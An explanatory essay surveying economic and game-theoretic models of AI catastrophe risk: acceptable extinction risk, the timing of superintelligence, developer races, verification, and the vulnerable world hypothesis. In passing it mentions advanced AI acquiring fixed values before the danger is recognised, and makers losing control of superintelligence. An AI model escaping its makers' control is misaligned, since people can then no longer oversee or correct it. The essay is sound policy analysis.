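Jones compares the yearly growth with the value of the lives at risk. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need for extra money. They should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain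 from growth.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%. If the AI were twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, society should not use it in either case.

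When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good money can make life. With γ at 2, a year of American life today is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and a year with infinite wealth would be worth only 7, so that improvement is worth at most a one-in-seven chance of death. The highest acceptable risk is only half as large, about 7%, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much of the same benefit.

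Jones also works out the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking for three versions of a successful AI:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column explains most of the apparent disagreement with Bostrom. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and in Jones's model extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does. People with γ at 2 or 3 should accept a risk of only a few percent for wealth alone, but more than one in four for much longer lives. Anyone who cites Bostrom in favor of speed therefore needs to believe that AI will greatly extend life, not just make people richer.

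Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* to include safety pauses and growth without AI. Both additions weaken the case for taking large risks. A 2025 correction slightly strengthened this conclusion because the original code had missed some cases in which a pause was best.

### Whether standing still is safe

Stopping progress also has risks if dangerous technology already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the growth rate with the lowest total risk of catastrophe is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth can bring protective technology sooner, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, which can produce what economists call a Kuznets curve, where a problem worsens as a country develops and then improves.

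As an illustration with invented figures, suppose existing weapons give humanity a 0.5% chance of extinction each year until it develops adequate defences in a century. The total risk is about 39%. If progress were twice as fast, the defences would arrive in 50 years and the total would be 22%. Faster growth might also make each year more dangerous, an effect included in Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model. But even at 0.8% a year, the total over 50 years would be 33%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the higher yearly danger may be worth it because there are fewer dangerous years. In this example, faster progress increases the total risk only if it more than doubles the yearly risk.

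The argument works for what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call *state risk*, the danger of living with technology that already exists. It is weaker for *transition risk*, the danger of developing something new. Doing the same dangerous experiments earlier leaves the total transition risk unchanged, they explain in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). But if rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, faster growth increases the total. That could easily happen with AI, because companies that rush have less time to test each model before they build the next.

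A reader commenting under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggests that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the state risk, or yearly danger, might fall close to zero because nobody would be inventing new threats. This is plausible for the danger from future inventions, but nuclear weapons would remain dangerous without any growth. The size of the state risk therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from existing technology.

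Wealth may also fail to buy safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could stop people from spending enough on safety. Advanced AI could also acquire fixed values before anyone recognises the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is an argument against slowing the whole economy. A rule that slows only one dangerous technology might have little effect on growth, so one can accept their conclusion and still favor such a rule. AI is a harder case because it might be both the main danger and the best source of protection against other dangers.

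### Learning before it is too late

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, society learns over time whether a new technology is harmful, and may be unable to abandon a harmful one. As Jones summarises the result, delaying adoption can be best when the costs are partly irreversible. Adoption should start slowly and speed up as evidence of safety grows. If the possible damage increases with the technology's power, society should sometimes adopt a fast-improving technology more slowly than one that improves gradually.

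Suppose, again with invented figures, that a technology is equally likely to be harmless and bring 100 units of benefit or to be harmful and do 80 units of permanent damage. Adopting it at once is worth 10 units on average. Waiting a year to find out which it is would reduce the benefit to 95 units, but people could then adopt it only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth 47.5 on average. If they could instead switch off a harmful version after losing only 2 units, adopting at once would be worth 49, more than waiting. Irreversible harm therefore favors delay, but only if people can learn something useful during the wait.

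Bostrom finds that safety tests can either shorten or lengthen the delay before launch when researchers do not know how dangerous a system is. In one scenario in his model, the tests cut the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers can launch early when the results are good. In another, they raise it from 1.3 years to 3.2. So a rule that depends on test results can do better than a fixed delay, provided that developers obey it when the results are bad.

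### Future generations

Many readers objected that Bostrom leaves out future people, which matters a lot in the timing example. On the person-affecting standard, waiting does harm because 2.5% of people die each year. On a standard that counted only humanity's survival, those deaths would not matter, since humanity can survive them. The harm from waiting would be the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. Nobody knows that chance, but suppose it is 0.1%. If safety work reduced the AI risk by 10% a year, it would be best to launch when that risk reached about 1%, instead of 20%. Starting from a risk of 20%, that would mean a delay of 30 years instead of none.

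Caring even a little about the future changes how long it is best to wait. The reader who noticed the misprint in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

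Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting standard is correct, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated moral view, and thinks it useful to work out each part separately. His earlier papers worked out the impersonal standard, and in 2003 he showed that it could justify very long delays. He also argued that governments in practice care mostly about their existing citizens. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

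In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of making bold claims that he can disown when challenged. The complaint is only partly fair. Bostrom states his moral standard at the start of his paper and again in its conclusion, although the surgery analogy is easy to quote without it.

Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones nearly stops discounting the future, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7% to 3% with γ at 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that the choice is now or never. If people could wait and get the same longer lives at a lower risk, future generations would have good reason to want them to wait.

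People also don't need to care about future generations to support more safety work. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025) estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases Jones considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future people are given no weight.

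More spending on safety could reduce the risk without a longer delay. If it doubled the rate of safety progress in the timing example from 10% to 20% a year, the best delay for a starting risk of 40% would be 6.4 years instead of 6.9, and the risk at launch would be 11% instead of 20%.

### Who bears the risk

Many living people also have far more or fewer years left than the average. Under the timing rule, someone with 8 years left would prefer to launch once the risk fell to 56%, but someone with 60 years left would wait until it reached 14%. Bostrom accepts that old, ill and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch. He argues that policy should favor an earlier date if it gives extra weight to the people who are worst off.

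That argument assumes that the worst-off people would receive the treatments. A reader asked what would happen if only the rich did. Suppose a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40. The average would be 176 years, so launching would raise the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would face a risk of death from the launch and gain no extra years.

Another critic pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model does not distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people. Almost everyone would condemn a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom replied that the model only calculates when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal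 outcomes. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they also count against basing policy on life expectancy alone.

The risk also raises a question of consent, because nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström argues that developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom replied to a similar objection that a patient still needs to know the odds, and that one can calculate them without settling who should decide. That is true, but it leaves open whether a company may act on the calculation.

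### Guesses about safety

Most of the numbers used in these models are guesses. Jones calls the yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". Bostrom says he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily and advises readers not to dwell on exact figures. Some of the guesses greatly affect the results. If ordinary medicine first reduced the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause in the scenario above would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a starting risk of 50%. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but gave no estimate.

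The most important unknown for policy may be how quickly safety research reduces the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise both a low risk and a short delay without knowing that rate. The model covers an AI company's progress from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which would take 18 months at full speed. At that speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The regulator wants to keep the risk near 1% a month and allows at most a year's delay.

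Gan proposes that the company first put all its computing power into safety research and then follow its original development path. Growth in computing power, which quadruples every year, limits the loss from this delay. After a year, the company can do its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises this way, the total risk falls to 8%. Customers lose all of the value of the company's services over the first two years, and 13% of it over five years.

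If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's main estimate, the regulator cannot keep both promises and would have to accept either more danger or a longer delay. Gan limits the delay to one year because a rival might otherwise catch up, but the rival makes no decisions in the model. Bostrom also assumes that somebody can choose the launch date, although he acknowledges that nobody fully controls it. A company that believed a seven-year delay was best for the world could still expect a competitor to launch first.

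## Why competitors do not slow down alone

A developer that slows down for safety bears all the disadvantages of the delay but gets only part of the benefit, because a lower risk of catastrophe protects its competitors too. Each developer may therefore wait for another to go first, and a danger they all recognise can go unchecked. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when this happens and what could prevent it.

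### Two developers

Suppose two companies are developing the same dangerous technology, and each can be careful or rush. The table shows the value of each outcome, first to company A and then to company B, after allowing for the danger.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. Rushing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 when they could have had 3 if both had been careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Warning the companies about the danger again won't help, because the payoffs already include it. A promise won't help either, since each company would gain by breaking it.

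Now suppose that rushing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a company that cuts corners is likely to cause a disaster that ruins it too. If A expects B to be careful, A prefers to be careful too, and once both are careful, neither has a reason to change. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or stag hunt. Both companies can stay careful without the threat of penalties, but they may still both rush, because a company that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing.

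Each company's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other. If A thinks there is a probability q that B will be careful, being careful is worth 3q to A on average, and rushing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Being careful is better when q is above one half. If falling behind were a disaster for A, worth −4 instead of 0, q would have to be above five-sixths. Inspections that let each company see what the other is doing can give them this confidence.

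In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange from the January 2026 World Economic Forum that fits the second game. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would carry on even if it knew that its competitors would pause. Amodei said he would prefer such a pause but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get, which is consistent with either game.

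### How bad the danger has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out when one game turns into the other. Let W be the gain from being first to build a safe superintelligence, D the loss from a catastrophe, and p the probability that whoever builds it causes one. If a developer's rival has paused, pausing too is worth 0 and building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD. Pausing is better when

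p > W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes an assurance game when the risk of catastrophe reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, a risk of 1% is enough. The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in the formula, because the formula covers the case where the rival has already paused. But that harm determines how much a developer must trust its rival before pausing.

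The formula also gives Bostrom's threshold of 97% if W is the 1,360 years of life that success adds and D the 40 that failure costs. A developer with those values would keep building at almost any risk, even after every rival had stopped. If everyone got the longer life whoever won, all the developers would prefer racing to a shared pause, so there would be no dilemma. People who disagree about how much risk is acceptable will therefore disagree about which game describes the race.

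Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, assume instead that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically and militarily important mental work. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. A careful country has a chance x of beating one that rushes, where x is less than half. If either country rushes, both pay a cost c. Rushing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

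(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, rushing gains a country 24. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost is below 24 and an assurance game when it is above. Even in the assurance game both countries may rush, because the full cost falls on both as soon as one rushes, so the other gains nothing by being careful.

That last assumption is harsh, because a careful country might still win and build the safer system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this. In their model, a country that races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a country that puts safety first has none but is slower. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and the two countries are equally capable. With the paper's lower setting for uncertainty, its formulas give three results:

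- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, the game is an assurance game.
- If it is worse than that, each country puts safety first even if the other races.

A fourth outcome is possible when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then puts safety first and the other country races, because neglecting safety is its best hope of catching up. The leader's chance of winning falls to 62%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Trust cannot prevent it, because the country behind would race even if it were sure that the leader would put safety first.

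They also argue that the danger looks worse to governments than it did a few years ago, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This is weak evidence about payoffs, since a government can found an institute and still want to win. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.)

Some authors model the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma by leaving the shared danger out of the payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), countries value their capability relative to their rival's, so any country that pauses alone loses. The paper justifies this by arguing that strategic defeat is an immediate risk, while the risk from misaligned AI is in the future. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage,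 also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would do this, rivals might go to war to stop a state from building it, and its makers might lose control of it. A state whose main goal is survival has to count those risks too.

### Playing more than once

Competitors who meet repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose the two companies play the original prisoner's dilemma every year, and each is careful until the other rushes, after which it rushes forever. Let δ (delta) be the value of a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Being careful forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Rushing now brings 4 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Being careful is at least as good when

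3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3

Most companies value next year's profits at far more than a third of this year's, which favors cooperation but does not guarantee it. Two companies that each expect the other to rush will both rush. Cooperation also breaks down if they know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the final round, so both rush then, which removes the reason to be careful in the round before, and so on back to the start.

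A race with a decisive winner weakens cooperation in two ways. First, δ has to include the chance of a next round. If the companies value next year at 90% of this year but there is a 70% chance that somebody wins before then, δ is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, which is too low. Second, the prize for cheating grows. If rushing alone were worth 40 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 37/39, or about 95%. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful countries earn more in the meantime than racing ones. The first condition becomes harder to meet as AGI gets closer.

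In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking AI companies would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate. A company whose AI gets ahead of that research exposes both companies to the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each company can speed up, slow down or pause at any time.

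In an example with invented figures, racing instead of keeping pace with safety research adds 20 percentage points to a company's yearly profit growth if its rival's speed doesn't change. If both race, they take business from each other and each gains only 5 points. If running ahead of safety research carries a constant disaster risk below 5% a year, the companies race. Between 5% and 20%, racing and keeping pace are both stable, as in an assurance game. Above 20%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

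Secrecy makes the slower pace harder to sustain. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice cheating until the release. Suppose in the same example that safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can, and that the companies discount future profits by 12% a year. At a 6% risk, they can keep to the slower pace only if rivals detect cheating within about 11 months. At a 10% risk, the limit is about four and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, follow companies' internal progress.

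### When knowing more is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model that seems to lead to the opposite conclusion about openness. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

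A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. Lowering it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s · e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

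s · e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e · n)

If μ/(e · n) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

If every capability is public, the best team wins but has to guard against the second. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows complete safety. The following risks of disaster come from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2:

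| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams that have it can tell when the race is close, which is when cutting corners helps them most. A team that knows nothing has to use the same policy in close races and easy ones. More teams and more enmity also raise the risk in this table, though the paper includes cases where extra teams lower it.

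The two results about openness are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, so openness only reveals who is ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, openness lets a company see its rival speeding up and respond. A public ranking of AI capabilities could therefore make a race more dangerous, while inspections that check whether companies are keeping an agreement could make it safer. But quick detection can have a drawback when stopping is permanent, as in *Racing to Ruin*, because a company that can soon confirm that its rival has stopped may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

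*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a race with more companies is riskier, because each company puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. When the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though the winner can expect to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate".

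That is an argument for fewer developers, which conflicts with the case for Little Tech. The effect of restricting computing power also depends on the number of companies. Giving each company more resources makes a race among many companies riskier, but it can leave more for safety when there are only a few.

### Twenty people who mean well

A dangerous project can go ahead even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's 20 most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Each wants what is best for the world. If the project is in fact harmful and each country has a 5% chance of misjudging it and going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

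1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The chance that at least one country goes ahead would be 5% with one country and over 99% with 100. The most optimistic country decides for everyone, and its estimate is likely to be too high because it is the highest of many. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, released European rabbits in Australia, saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but hadn't, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

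The calculation assumes that the countries make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed study, their mistakes would tend to coincide, and the chance that at least one would act would be closer to 5% than to 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to the group, or go ahead only if the project looks good by a wide margin. Careful bidders in an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually someone who overestimated it. Penalties for selfish behaviour would not help, since the countries already agree about what they want.

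*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the other side, and the same arithmetic can support it. If a new idea is good but each of 20 investors has only a 5% chance of recognizing this, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fund it. If all 20 had to agree, almost no unusual idea would be funded. The freedom to act alone is therefore valuable when a bad project mainly hurts its backers, but dangerous when it can permanently harm everyone. Requiring agreement also lets any member block a good project, as a veto can in the UN Security Council.

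### Penalties, checks and payments

The simplest way out of a prisoner's dilemma is to change the payoffs. In the original table, a fine of more than 1 for rushing makes being careful the better choice whatever the other company does. With a fine of 2, rushing brings 2 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and −1 instead of 1 against one that rushes. But the companies have to expect to be fined. If inspectors catch only a quarter of those who rush, the fine has to be above 4 to have the same effect.

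The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why good intentions are rarely enough to make a group cooperate. In a large group, each member's contribution makes little difference, so people leave the work to others unless somebody forces them to contribute or rewards them for it. Small groups do better, because one member may gain enough to act alone and members can see who isn't helping. By that reasoning, a handful of leading AI companies should find it easier to cooperate than thousands of small ones.

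Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without outside force. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had made their own rules. The Swiss village of Törbel ruled in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting cows. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. Most of her cases were local and allowed people to learn from mistakes, so they are less reassuring about a race in which the first violation could be decisive.

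Countries have no government above them to fine them, so a treaty has to make joining and complying worthwhile for each country, as the economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). One method is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty binds nobody until enough countries have joined. Countries can then sign without the risk of slowing down while most others carry on. Trade restrictions can make staying out expensive, as they did in the ozone treaty. But Barrett's models suggest that when countries would gain most from cooperating, a treaty that enforces itself often attracts only a few members. A clause for AI would have to name the leading developers, because a treaty with 100 members is of little use if the one country outside it develops the technology first.

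Side payments can bring in a country that would lose by joining. In the original table, a company that rushes against a careful rival gains 1, and the rival loses 3. The rival could therefore offer the company 2 to stay careful, and both would be better off than if the company rushed. The payment has to depend on verified behaviour, or the company could take the money and rush anyway. Side payments also give others a reason to threaten to rush to get paid.

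### What optimists can reply

The payoff of 4 may be unrealistic for harms that customers can see and companies can afford. Customers avoid products that harm them, and courts make careless companies pay, so rushing may already be less profitable than being careful. Amodei has similarly hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. But liability deters companies less when the damage could exceed what they are worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is at most $10 billion.

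An optimist can also accept the danger and still reject most regulation. In an assurance game, each company prefers to slow down if the others do, so they need only trust and verification. This is a good argument against heavy penalties if the race really is such a game and no company is far enough behind to gamble on racing. But it still leaves room for some restraint, because the companies would be slowing down under an agreement made before any harm occurred.

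The third reply is that it can be dangerous for the most careful developer to slow down. In the public-information version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety depends on its lead, so a leader that let others catch up would take more risk. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and several companies may each believe that they are the careful one. If they all speed up for that reason, no company gains a lead and the race gets faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can do better by credibly committing to a slower pace, because its rivals should then slow down too.

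### Telling the games apart

Companies' public requests for regulation don't show which game they are in, because in either game a company could sincerely want a rule that also bound its rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. But Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) says they may just want to block new competitors. In September, Vice President JD Vance called such requests "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). Support for rules that burden the largest companies more than newcomers would be better evidence of sincerity.

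TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that none of the companies endorsing a slower pace had said which model would arrive later because of it. One would expect this both in a prisoner's dilemma and in an assurance game whose players don't yet trust each other, so a refusal to slow down alone doesn't show which of the two the companies are in.

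A much better test would be for one leading developer to slow down in a way its rivals could verify. If they also slowed down without any threat of penalties, that would suggest an assurance game. If they sped up, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, or subversion if only the developers who were behind did so. The test would set back whoever went first, but a short pause on one kind of training might be enough to learn something.

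In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose in each round between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that increased their own risk of losing everything. If both players always chose safety, each could expect 59 points. If neither ever did, each could expect 68 before accounting for the risk of losing everything, so racing was worse for both once that risk exceeded about 13%. Falling behind made players choose safety less often, as Roussel and colleagues predict for the weaker country. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with AI models, which followed more extreme policies than people did. These experiments can show how players behave when the payoffs are known, but not what the payoffs are for real companies.

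Researchers could partly measure some of those payoffs by estimating how much time a company saves by skipping safety tests, how long a lead in AI lasts before others catch up, and how long a new model can stay secret. Small savings and short leads would make a prisoner's dilemma less likely. Sharing safety evidence would also help distinguish bad incentives from the unilateralist's curse. If a company stopped a project after seeing its rivals' test results, it had probably misjudged the danger. If it agreed with them about the danger but continued anyway, better information alone would not be enough to stop it.

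## The vulnerable world hypothesis

An agreement between a few companies helps only if no one else has the dangerous technology. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if almost anyone could use it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but never a black one, which Bostrom puts down to luck. They cannot put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version of the hypothesis to a speech the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima.

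The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is the present state of the world, and it has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
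- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so it has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when their security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by 15% at most. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he is asking what would justify drastic changes in government, and a disaster of this size might. Much stronger policing and global governance could in principle prevent the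 devastation, so he does not claim that civilisation is doomed.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which it took only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

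Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Perhaps he and Albert Einstein could have convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. Universities would then have closed their physics departments, and the physicists they dismissed would have wondered why. Some would have worked it out and told their friends. Even if no American had talked, scientists abroad would have made the same discovery.

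The government could have tried to remove the ingredients instead. Metal is everywhere, but police could have confiscated glass and batteries. People would have hidden some, and extortionists, people seeking revenge and the curious would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, society survives without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and with summary executions for anyone who keeps the materials. In the pessimistic version, society breaks up into factions that fight with nuclear weapons, and anyone who later rebuilds civilisation rediscovers the bomb.

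Real nuclear weapons are expensive because their materials are hard to make, not because of the energy they release. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity. The difficulty of making the materials, which nobody could have known about in 1933, makes cities safer than they are in Bostrom's story.

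### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of a *Type-1 vulnerability*, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, there would be 800 attackers in a world of eight billion people. They would not need to cooperate or even know of each other. If each killed 1.5 million people in one city, the death toll would be 1.2 billion, which meets Bostrom's threshold. He thinks more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter, which would mean more than 8,000 attackers.

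A weapon that is harder to make can also qualify if a single use does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom expects that some group would do it within a few years. Even excellent police could not prevent this. If they stopped each of 800 attackers with 99.9% reliability, the chance that at least one got through would be

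1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ = 55%

In a *Type-2a vulnerability*, the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". From the 1960s, both superpowers could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and each side would have had reason to attack for fear that the other was about to. Bostrom suggests that a developer in a race to superintelligence could similarly launch an unsafe system because a more reckless rival would otherwise take the lead.

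A *Type-2b vulnerability* involves a great many people who each do slight damage. In the "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3. No driver or farmer could cause that alone, but each would still save money by burning fuel. Bostrom guesses that half the world's population might take an action that saved them less than 1% of their income, even if civilisation could not survive that many people taking it.

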